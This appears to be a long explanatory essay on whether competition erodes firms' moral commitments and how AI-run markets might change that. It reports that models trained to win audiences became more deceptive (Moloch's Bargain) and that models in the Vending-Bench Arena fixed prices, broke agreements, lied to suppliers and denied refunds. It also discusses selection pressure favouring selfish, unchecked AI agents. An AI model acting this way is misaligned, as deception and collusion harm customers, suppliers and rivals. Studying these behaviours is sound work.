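Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. If so, skilled staff partly compensate a company for its moral commitments, as shoppers do when they pay more for certified coffee, and rivals raise their own standards.

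Dario Amodei's evidence that rivals copy a company's restraint to avoid losing recruits is his own experience of recruiting for a company that benefits from the claim. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise the practice to help them get the job. A count of practices that rivals adopted soon after losing recruits over them would be more convincing.

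There is independent evidence that employees care about such limits. Dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, even though their own employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Such employees can make it harder for a rival to abandon a limit if they are hard to replace and willing to leave. This pressure would weaken if AI took over more of the research, because developers would then need fewer of them.

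Amodei acknowledges that a race to the top works best when the company setting the example is also the leader, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that gives up its lead to be careful therefore loses some influence over its rivals, but protecting that lead gives them another reason to hurry.

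## Whether AI-run competition would strengthen the selection

People still make most business decisions. Managers set prices, purchasing officers pick suppliers, and engineers can refuse to work on weapons. If AI systems took over these decisions, they could change how firms grow, imitate each other and win customers, which could make costly moral commitments easier or harder to keep.

### Three arguments that it would

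*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three because companies will give their agents different goals and limits, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the most useful agents will win more customers.

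In Hendrycks's scenario, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Meanwhile, companies stop checking their agents' work because checking costs money and months pass without a correction. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

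This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If chances to break the law undetected are worth 2 per cent of a firm's surplus, law-abiding firms that began with half of all resources would still hold 47 per cent after their rivals had grown a thousandfold. Having fewer options can also be an advantage. A supplier may offer better terms to an agent that cannot cheat, if the supplier can verify this.

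Dafoe (2020) argues in *AI Governance* that competition can cause what he calls value erosion. When safety reduces performance and competition is intense, decision-makers cut corners on safety, and they have the same reason to sacrifice any other value that reduces performance. Dafoe suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. EA Forum's *Value erosion* describes the final step, in which countries, companies or autonomous AIs with bad values outcompete the rest and lock those values in. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that a group with an advantage eventually forces others to adopt its methods or lose their resources to it, so his account includes both adaptation and selection.

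The argument is weakest in assuming that a value reduces performance. Parents pay more for a safer car seat, and carmakers advertise their safety records, so competition can raise standards that buyers care about and can see.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the customers, workers and governments that help to offset the cost of a moral commitment. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and easier to expand, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Workers' share of the economy's income, which was about 60 per cent in the United States over the past century, then falls. With less money, people have less influence as customers, and strikes lose force because employers can manage without the strikers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies also use their growing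 wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes these changes harder to reverse.

If this is right, the owner who refuses child labour could lose her ethical customers and the factory inspectors at about the same time. But her customers would still be people, since AI systems don't need shirts. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through investments or government payments even as their share of the economy shrank, and could then pay extra for ethical shirts. She would be much worse off in their more extreme scenario, in which people struggle to afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

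All three arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of firms run by AI.

### Six things that AI could change

AI could affect at least six of the factors that determine how strong selection is, and its effect on most of them could either strengthen or weaken selection.

| Factor | How AI could strengthen selection | How AI could weaken it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Committed firms lose share faster than new ones appear | Persuasion and law-making also speed up | Argued |
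| Slack | Rivals cut costs more thoroughly | Pricing software keeps prices high | Cost-cutting argued, higher prices measured |
| Accuracy of copying | Rivals copy profitable conduct exactly | Firms copy their own scruples exactly | Argued |
| Ease of entry | Unscrupulous firms start up cheaply | Scrupulous firms do too | Argued |
| Employees who object | Firms need fewer of them | AI systems refuse some tasks | Argued, with a few real cases |
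| Visibility of conduct | False claims become more persuasive | Buyers can check claims cheaply | False claims measured in simulations, checking argued |

Committed firms lose the same share each time their rivals double in size, whether growth is fast or slow. Faster growth makes those doublings more frequent, but the campaigns, court cases and changes of heart that lead owners to take up commitments may not speed up with it. Suppose that, whatever the growth rate, 0.1 per cent of uncommitted resources passes each year to owners who take up a commitment costing 10 per cent of surplus. The committed share would then settle at 10 per cent with growth of 10 per cent a year, but at only 1 per cent with growth of 100 per cent.

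Slack could shrink because AI makes some commitments relatively more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to become a competitive handicap, which would make oversight itself a costly moral commitment. If an AI system processes a purchase order for 10p and a person's time to check it costs £1.50, the check makes processing 16 times as expensive. The £1.50 hardly matters on a £1,000 order, but it is 30 per cent of the value of a £5 order. A firm could reduce the cost by checking all the large orders and a random sample of the small ones.

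More accurate copying helps a firm preserve its own commitments. If each new manager has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the founder's scruple, the scruple has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five changes of management. A firm that installs the same AI system in every branch copies any scruple built into it. But a rival that obtains a profitable system can copy it just as exactly, and may be able to test which of its practices produce the profit. Alchian's imitators could not run such tests, so they might copy a lucky firm's scruples along with its machinery.

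Selection also works only if firms differ. If most firms in an industry rent the same few models, the developers' rules determine much of how those firms behave, and a rule that binds every firm puts none of them at a disadvantage. Hendrycks expects variety to persist because companies will adapt their agents to different tasks.

By making management and marketing cheaper, AI should make it easier to start a firm. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a single for-profit entrant can bring every supplier down to its standard, so easier entry particularly threatens scruples that most people in a trade share. It also helps scrupulous founders, who could replace some of the firms that give up their commitments. AI does less to help either kind of founder enter a trade that requires a factory or a government licence.

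Employees can help a firm keep a moral commitment by accepting lower pay or threatening to leave, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a harmful industry could easily use competent AI workers instead. Suppose lower pay covers the last 10p of the extra cost of adult labour on each shirt. If AI replaces nine in ten employees, the lower pay of those who remain covers only 1p, leaving the firm 9p short. An AI system may also refuse a task, as Claude did at one American agency, but a firm or agency can switch to a model that does not refuse, as the Pentagon did over several months.

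Shoppers could learn more about how goods are made if they use AI assistants that read inspection reports. If buyers would pay 60p extra for a shirt made by adults, and assistants told nine in ten of them who made it, the seller would receive an average of 54p more per shirt, enough to cover the 50p cost. This helps honest sellers only if the assistants can tell true reports from false ones, and AI makes convincing false reports easy to write.

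### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to compete for an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which is about competition that destroys what the competitors value.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

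In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each product. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who each commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

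A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked for false or harmful content in messages written before and after training. In the main results, each gain in success came with a rise in such content.

| Task | Reported gain in success | Type of content | Reported rise | Rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing | 14.0% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation | 22.3% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
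| Elections | 4.9% | Populist rhetoric | 12.5% | 26.69% to 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation | 188.6% | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 16.3% | 1.60% to 1.86% |

The percentages for gains and for rises in false or harmful content are not comparable. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its sales contests against the untrained one. If each win were a sale, it would sell about 29 per cent more than its rival. The rises in false or harmful content are relative to the starting rate, which was often low. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

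Some of the pairs also combine figures from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7 per cent more deceptive. The 14.0 per cent rise in deception came from the other training method, which gained 5.9 points. In elections, the gain of 4.9 points came from a Llama model, while the rises in disinformation and populism came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same run.

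The sales figure is particularly fragile. GPT-4o checked the pitches for deception three times. In two of the checks, the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the other check.

The rise in false social media posts is much larger, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. In one post, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. But the same training method reduced the number of false posts from Llama by 29 per cent, even though its posts became more popular. Training a model to win an audience can therefore make it more accurate.

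El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Deceptive marketing still rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that deception was the reason. Nobody in the test bought anything, so nobody could find out after a purchase that a pitch was false. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A customer who received a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish made-up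 claims like this.

The experiment compared trained models with the same models before training. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help show how much of the change came from competing for customers and how much from retraining of any kind.

Even with these limits, the results show how a firm could become less honest without anyone deciding to lie. The owner asks only for pitches that sell, and the training reinforces whatever customers chose. Like the managers in Alchian's industry, she could truthfully say that she had never lowered her standards, but her own firm's conduct would have changed.

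A developer can prevent some of this for all its customers at once. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media. The restriction is open to leakage, because a campaign can avoid it by using a freely available model.

### Rival vending machines

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to exploit the model. In its Arena mode, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, publishes the results.

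In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 when running a vending machine alone, and had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs said in its June post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock to dictate the competitor's prices.

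Andon Labs then tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

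If the three machines each sold 100 bottles a day at $2.15, each would make a daily profit of $65. A machine that cut its price to $2.14 and took all 300 sales would make $192, so there is an incentive to undercut the others.

Opus 5 went further than Sol, breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Retail Systems, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026).

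These tests do not establish that dishonesty is profitable. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article's source for this was Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Models also differ in how well they forecast demand or manage stock, which could matter more than whether they lie. A fairer test would run the same model many times with and without an enforced rule against lying.

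Some of the misconduct also helped customers. Price fixing harms buyers, so breaking a price-fixing agreement usually helps them. Lying to suppliers and denying refunds are better examples of giving up a scruple for profit.

Newer models have not always behaved worse than earlier ones, either. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned the deceptive negotiating of earlier versions, but that Fable 5 returned to it. Developers' training choices can evidently improve or worsen such conduct from one release to the next.

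Those choices may depend on what customers can see. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending simulation, notes that tests of AI sellers score them mainly on accumulated financial results. A shopkeeper who chooses a model by its score learns how much money it made but not how many agreements it broke. If enough shopkeepers choose this way, and if lying really does raise profits, models that lie will spread even among owners who would rather be honest.

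### Software that keeps prices high

Competition between algorithms can leave prices high. Emilio Calvano and his colleagues reported in 2020 that simple pricing programs, which learned by trial and error in a simulated market, came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices, and that small changes to the agents' instructions affected those prices.

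Real markets provide some evidence too. Stephanie Assad and her colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with just two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Higher prices restore the slack that lets firms keep costly moral commitments. The shirt-maker in Shleifer's kind of market hires children when shirts sell for £9.75 but not when they sell for £9.85. Software that raised the price by 10p could therefore lead her to employ adults again, at her customers' expense. An owner in Dewatripont and Tirole's model would behave differently only if the low price had stopped her from covering her costs. A firm with no scruples would keep the extra money. Regulators may also stop the higher prices, and the Arena results suggest that rivals may do so first.

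### Whether competition produces decency

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questioned the premise in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that human kindness evolved under fierce competition, because groups whose members cooperate defeat individuals who fight alone. A society of competing AI systems might develop similar values for the same reason.

He also doubts that intense competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species survive. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising in countering it. An honest firm could be protected in a similar way, because customers in a trade full of cheats have a strong reason to seek out a seller that can prove its honesty.

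Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve.

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating is possible, and they have ways to prevent and punish it.
- They meet repeatedly and remember who cheated.
- They can communicate well enough to cooperate.
- They cannot calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

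AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember every past dealing, exchange information much faster and perhaps inspect each other's reasoning. But one system might become too powerful for the others to restrain. A very capable system might also work out each time whether cheating would benefit it, and then it would not need a general rule against cheating.

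Repeated dealings create a strong incentive to cooperate. In the vending example, keeping the agreement earns $65 a day, while breaking it earns $192 once and then nothing if the others retaliate for good. Under that threat, keeping it is more profitable as long as each day has at least a two-in-three chance of being followed by another day of trading. The models in the Arena broke their agreements even though they had a simulated year of dealings. They may not have expected lasting retaliation, or the pseudonyms may have made it harder for them to build reputations.

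Millidge doubts that slack protects values, because he thinks agents free from competition drift at random, mostly for the worse. Slack lets a firm act on a scruple, but the scruple has to come from somewhere else. One reader of the published talk replied, however, that competition does not reliably produce goodness either.

Several readers asked whether cooperation among AI systems would include people. One pointed out that companies make agreements and care about their reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another thought humans' treatment of other species was not encouraging. Hendrycks raises a similar doubt, arguing that AI systems will return favours only while people have something to offer them, much as people seldom cooperate with ravens.

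The child in a workshop is already in this position because she has no power over the owner and cannot damage his reputation. She does not meet Millidge's first condition and gains little from the others. Another reader distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from cooperating only while it is useful. Sol's agreement on prices was useful to Sol only until the other models had signed up.

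People with power sometimes protect those who have none, as British Dissenters did when they used their votes against the slave trade. AI systems could do the same if enough of them cared about powerless people and had something the others needed. Millidge recommends making as many AI systems as possible share human values, so that they can band together against the few that do not. Developers would have to instil that concern deliberately, since competition gives the systems little reason to acquire it, and preserve it in each new version.

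## Whether moral actors could compete now and pay later

The main reply to the selection argument is that moral actors need not lose ground if they can copy their rivals' methods and postpone spending on their aims. For example, an owner who gives a tenth of her profit to a hospital every year falls behind a rival who reinvests all of his. She could instead reinvest everything too, and build the hospital once no rival can threaten her business.

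### Giving every year or giving at the end

Suppose two owners each start with £1 million and earn a surplus of 10 per cent a year on their wealth, compounded continuously as in the share equation. One gives away a tenth of her surplus every year, so her wealth grows at 9 per cent. The other reinvests everything for 50 years and then gives it all away.

| | Gives every year | Waits 50 years |
|---|---|---|
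| Wealth after 50 years | £90 million | £148 million |
| Share of their combined wealth | 38% | 62% |
| Given away during the 50 years | £10 million | Nothing |
| Total given, if both then give everything | £100 million | £148 million |

The owner who waits gives almost 50% more, and a rival with no moral aims would have grown no faster than she did. Like the patient altruist in Blume and Easley's models, she keeps up with competitors by spending little while she waits.

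Whether the second owner does more good by waiting depends on what the first owner's early gifts achieve. Invested at 10 per cent, those £10 million of gifts would have grown to £58 million, which is the gap between the two fortunes. If the first owner spent the money on vaccinations, and the benefits also grew by 10 per cent a year because healthy children earn more and raise healthier families, the two owners would do equal good. Waiting is better only if money grows faster than the benefits of giving it, and even then it cannot help a child who dies this year.

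### From galaxies to strategy-stealing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the pessimistic view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined advanced minds that reproduce and compete freely, and argued that they could stay intelligent and productive while gradually eliminating everything people care about. Minds that only worked would outcompete minds that spent time on leisure or art. He thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

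In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of advanced technology, argued that moral actors' disadvantage could be tiny. He imagined two civilisations racing to settle distant galaxies with probes that build copies of themselves. One wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, the other only to spread. Every probe must carry a vast store of technical information anyway, so an added instruction to create happy lives after the race weighs almost nothing. Shulman suggested that it might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, or about four days over a journey of ten billion years.

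The argument relies on two features of this race. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before a small disadvantage can compound much. The probes can also keep their aims from changing by comparing copies of their instructions and correcting errors. Competition between clothing companies has no fixed end, and their managers are harder to copy than a probe's instructions.

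In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the general premise the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever an AI system with harmful aims could do to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally powerful group of people could do something similar and gain about as much influence, in a flexible form that lets them decide later how to use it. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy. Christiano treated the assumption as a starting point and listed eleven ways it might fail.

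He based it on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which analyses contests over a fixed total. Suppose 99 per cent of the players in a symmetrical contest form a coalition. They can split into 99 equal groups that each copy whatever the remaining 1 per cent do. All 100 groups then do equally well on average, so the coalition can expect 99 per cent of the prize.

A minority has no such guarantee. In a game Taylor uses to prove this, each player picks one of 1,000 actions, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on an action, leaving each outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. The outsiders together can then expect at most 0.1 per cent of the prize, even if they make up 49 per cent of the players. Firms that keep costly moral commitments are often a minority, so copying may not save them if their rivals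 act together.

### Commitments that cannot wait

In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several disadvantages that good actors might have even if they copied their rivals as closely as they could. Some of these apply only to certain kinds of commitment.

A moral commitment that limits the means an actor may use cannot be deferred. A government that has promised not to kill civilians breaks its promise the first time it kills one, however well it behaves after the war. A shirt-maker that objects to employing children violates its own principle if it employs them for 20 years before stopping. The same is true of rules against lying or torture. A plan to build a hospital or protect a forest can be deferred, as long as the delay does no irreversible harm to the patients or the forest.

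Some owners care more about results than about avoiding wrongdoing themselves, but the strategy that lets them win may itself do harm. Suppose an owner hires 50 children for 20 years to dominate her trade, then uses her position to keep 200 children out of the workshops for ten years. If she succeeds, she causes 1,000 child-years of labour and prevents 2,000. But if she has less than an even chance of winning, she should expect to cause more child labour than she prevents. The children she later spares are also different from the ones she employed.

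Andrew Carnegie managed to defer his giving, but it did not undo the harm he did before then. He wrote in 1889 that the rich should give away their fortunes during their lifetimes. Three years later his steel company cut wages at its Homestead works in Pennsylvania and locked out the workforce, and several workers died in the fighting that followed. He sold the business in 1901 and gave most of his fortune to libraries, universities and other causes, and the libraries were no less useful for having come late.

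Having dependants is another disadvantage. A state that has to shelter its civilians cannot spend the same money on attack, and an enemy can threaten those civilians. A firm that has promised to keep a town's only factory open faces a milder version of this problem. Neither can put off protecting these people until the contest is over, because they may have died or moved away by then.

Actors sometimes benefit from separating the work of competing from what they value. In Carlsmith's example, parents hire a security guard who has to be good at fighting, though their children do not. This partly answers Bostrom, since a society could leave the competing to ruthlessly efficient machines and keep art and leisure for itself. A workers' cooperative that exists to give its members decent jobs cannot separate the two, because the work is what it values.

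### Costs that fall on only one side

An actor that defers all its giving must still make sure that it will want to give later. It may need to vet new managers, audit subsidiaries and turn down partners that do not share its aims. A rival that does not care what its successors want can expand through anyone competent. If these checks cost 5 per cent of surplus, then by the share equation an actor that began with half of all resources would hold about 41 per cent after its rivals had grown a thousandfold. The cost affects every long-lived commitment, but particularly deferred ones, since all of the giving is still to come.

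Carlsmith also suggests that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. This matters most for commitments that need votes, donations or recruits. A politician can explain a tax cut more quickly than a duty to foreigners. But the moral side is not always at a disadvantage, as Britain's campaign against the slave trade showed.

Rivals who take less care may move faster, even if they would regret their mistakes. This makes it harder to keep commitments to test a product, consult the people affected or avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Copying a reckless rival does not solve the problem, because recklessness is worth less to an actor that cares about the damage.

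Suppose two governments are racing to develop a powerful technology. Either can rush, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins both. If neither rushes, each has an even chance of winning. The cautious government values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and a disaster at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0.

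The cautious government chooses first. If it waits, its rival will rush, because rushing is worth 1.8 to the rival and waiting only 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 to the cautious government, while rushing is worth 1.8 and conceding at once is worth 2. So it concedes, and the rival wins without taking the risk. Taylor's theorem does not apply here, because a disaster shrinks the total the two sides are competing for.

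### Actors that want only to grow

Strategy-stealing works best when everyone wants resources as a means to something else. Such actors stop putting resources into a contest when winning a little more would be worth less than the resources it would take. A power-maximiser has no reason to stop then, because its aim is growth. Carlsmith called power-maximisers "locusts" in his talk, but regretted the word during questions and proposed "power maximizer" instead.

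In a simple model, two actors each hold 50 units of resources and compete for a new territory worth 100. Each wins a share of the territory equal to its share of their combined spending. If both also value the resources they don't spend, each does best by spending 25 and ends up with 75. If one of them cares only about winning territory, it spends all 50. The other's best reply is to spend about 21, which wins it 29 units of the territory and leaves it with 59 in total. The actor that spent everything ends up with 71.

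The two ordinary actors would gain from an agreement to spend almost nothing, since each could then have nearly 100 units. A power-maximiser would refuse, because the agreement would give it 50 units of new territory instead of 71. Others would have to restrain it by force or by rules it could not escape.

No firm purely maximises power, but some come close for a while. A shirt company might sell below cost for years to gain customers, with no plan for any profits it later makes. A rival who needs her profits to fund a hospital can't sell below cost for long without giving up the hospital.

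Carlsmith admits that choosing power-maximisers as the opponent is a little unfair. It would be surprising if good values had no disadvantage against any possible set of values, and real competition may never produce the worst opponent. He also thinks competitiveness has no single ranking, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. But he sees gradual pressure towards power-maximisation, because an actor that starts to enjoy growth for its own sake gains a small advantage. Selection could therefore favour partial power-maximisers long before a complete one appeared.

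### Whether burning resources pays

The power-maximiser in the model gains because spending more always wins more, which may not be true of the contest over galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spread across many stars would find it relatively simple to launch a colonisation of the entire reachable universe. If so, ordinary actors could also reach distant territory using few resources, and burning whole galaxies would add little. For example, raising a probe from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy but makes it less than 1 per cent faster.

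Settled territory may also be easy to defend, because attackers have to cross enormous distances to reach it. An actor that arrived first could then protect its territory with a small part of its resources and use the rest as it liked. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the probability that defence is easy at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving power-maximisers alone would reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent. That estimate rests on the assumption that all of the value would be lost if defence were hard and none if it were easy.

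One objection is that if the first to arrive can hold the territory, easy defence makes the race to get there more intense. Over ten billion light years, a probe that is less than 1 per cent faster arrives 91 million years sooner. A power-maximiser could also spend its extra resources on more ships instead of faster ones. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be too large to dodge an attack, so protecting them could take a lot of resources. And if physics allowed a small group to set off a process that destroyed everything, good defences elsewhere would not help. The 80 per cent figure is an informed guess at best, because nobody has fought a war between stars.

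On Earth, states are closer than firms to the case where defence is easy. Conquest has been rare since 1945, so a state that grows more slowly than its neighbours usually keeps its land. A shirt-maker, by contrast, can lose her customers overnight, and she can hold her position cheaply only if she has something like a patent, a licence or a brand with loyal customers.

### Whether competition ever eases

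Postponing a moral commitment requires a later time to fulfill it. If money always grows faster than the benefits of giving, an owner who has reason to wait this year will have the same reason next year. Shulman's race has a natural end, because the settlers eventually run out of reachable galaxies. But an industry can attract new entrants indefinitely, and a leading state has to watch for the next rising power.

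An owner can stop competing by selling her business, as Carnegie did. This works if she wants to give money away, but not if she wants to run a decent workshop, since the buyer may not share that aim. A state doesn't have the option of selling. AI developers are in a similar position if they stay near the front of the field in the hope of using their influence later. When rivals are only a few months behind, a developer may never reach a point where it can safely give up some of its lead.

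Even a complete victory might not remove the competitive pressure, because divisions within a monopoly still compete for budgets and factions within a government still compete for office. Either contest can favour people who care more about winning than about the organisation's original purpose.

### Whether the aims survive the wait

Shulman was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's work on wasteful colonisation races. Hanson accepted that an actor could compete first and spend later, but pointed out that this required a lot of foresight and self-control. A company that has to be ruthless for 50 years will hire and promote people who are good at being ruthless. By the end, few of its managers may remember the moral goals that growth was supposed to fund.

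The advantage of waiting depends heavily on how likely an owner is to abandon her aims. Suppose each of the two owners in the first example has a 1 per cent chance every year of abandoning her aims and giving nothing more. The one who waits would give an expected £90 million, compared with £61 million for the one who gives every year. If waiting raised her yearly chance of abandonment to 1.8 per cent, the advantage would disappear. At 5 per cent, she would give an expected £11 million or so.

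Nobody has good estimates of these rates for firms, but there are reasons to think waiting raises them. Giving every year attracts employees who value it and reminds the owner why she wanted the money. Outsiders can also see when she stops giving, but if she is waiting to give later, they can't tell whether she has abandoned her plan.

Shulman argued that in space probes, a computer can preserve an instruction far more reliably than an animal preserves its genes. This is convincing for a fixed instruction that nobody needs to reinterpret, but less so for an AI system that has to redesign itself many times to keep up. Today's language models have no separate component that stores their aims, so a developer cannot hold those aims constant while improving everything else. A competitor that did not care which aims its successors had could skip checking whether they had been preserved and improve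 faster.

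## Whether coordination could protect moral commitments

An owner who cannot afford to wait until competition eases could try to bind her rivals to her standard. Suppose again that both shirt-makers dislike employing children, and that each would give up £15,000 a year to avoid it. While both employ adults, shirts sell for £10 and each owner earns £50,000. If one hires children instead and cuts his price to £9.80, he earns £80,000, while his rival earns £30,000 if she matches his price but still employs adults. If both hire children, the price falls to £9.50 and each earns £50,000.

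The table shows an owner's yearly profit, minus £15,000 if that owner employs children.

| | Rival employs adults | Rival employs children |
|---|---|---|
| Employ adults | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Employ children | £65,000 | £35,000 |

Employing children is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both owners end up with £35,000 when they could have had £50,000 by both employing adults. If a law fines offenders £80,000 and inspectors catch one in four each year, the expected fine is £20,000. This lowers the bottom row to £45,000 and £15,000, so employing adults becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Adult labour still adds 50p to the cost of a shirt, but paying it no longer puts either owner at a disadvantage.

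### What a common rule needs

A rule like this works only under certain conditions.

- Somebody can observe whether each firm is keeping it.
- The expected penalty is larger than the gain from cheating.
- Few competitors are outside its reach.
- Newcomers have to accept it before they can enter the market.

If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the expected fine would be £8,000, and cheating would be profitable again. Parliament could double the fine to £160,000, but a workshop with £40,000 in the bank could not pay that. The penalty also has to deter the least scrupulous owner. An owner who does not mind employing children gains £30,000 by cheating while his rival employs adults, so an expected fine of £20,000 would not stop him.

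Competitors outside a rule's reach can undermine it even if everyone bound by it obeys. If two domestic owners obey a law against child labour and make shirts for £9.50 each, a foreign workshop that uses child labour to make them for £9 can sell them for £9.40. The domestic owners would lose 10p on every shirt they sold at that price, and the law would have moved child labour abroad.

### Twenty years of binding only American firms

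Bribery is a good test of common rules, because a bribe that wins a contract is the kind of misconduct Shleifer expects competition to spread. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American firms, and any company listed on an American stock exchange, to bribe a foreign official. This law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, was the first of its kind, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Four Takeaways from the DOJ’s New Guidelines* (2025). Germany, by contrast, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable profits until the late 1990s.

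American firms soon complained. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed 250 corporations about the law for *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981). More than 30 per cent of respondents said they had lost overseas business because of it, and about 55 per cent said complying cost more than it was worth. But GAO had no quantifiable evidence of the effect on foreign business, and managers who have lost contracts may prefer to blame the law.

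Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, later provided better evidence by comparing American business in countries where bribery was common with American business elsewhere. He examined foreign investment, aircraft exports, joint ventures and the ratio of capital to labour, and all four suggested that American activity in the more corrupt countries fell sharply after 1977. Foreign competitors had taken much of the business, and Hines concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important.

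In 1988, instead of repealing the US ban on bribing foreign officials, Congress required the government to negotiate similar rules with other countries. The negotiations led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Governments signed the convention at the end of 1997, and it now has 46 members. Each promises to punish its own firms for bribing officials abroad.

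*Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) describes how members check on each other. Officials from member countries examine each government's laws, then how it applies them, and then, in a third phase that began in 2010, whether it brings cases. No country can block a critical report about itself. Members brought 259 cases between 2005 and 2009, and 641 in the five years after the third phase began.

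### What the rule cost British firms

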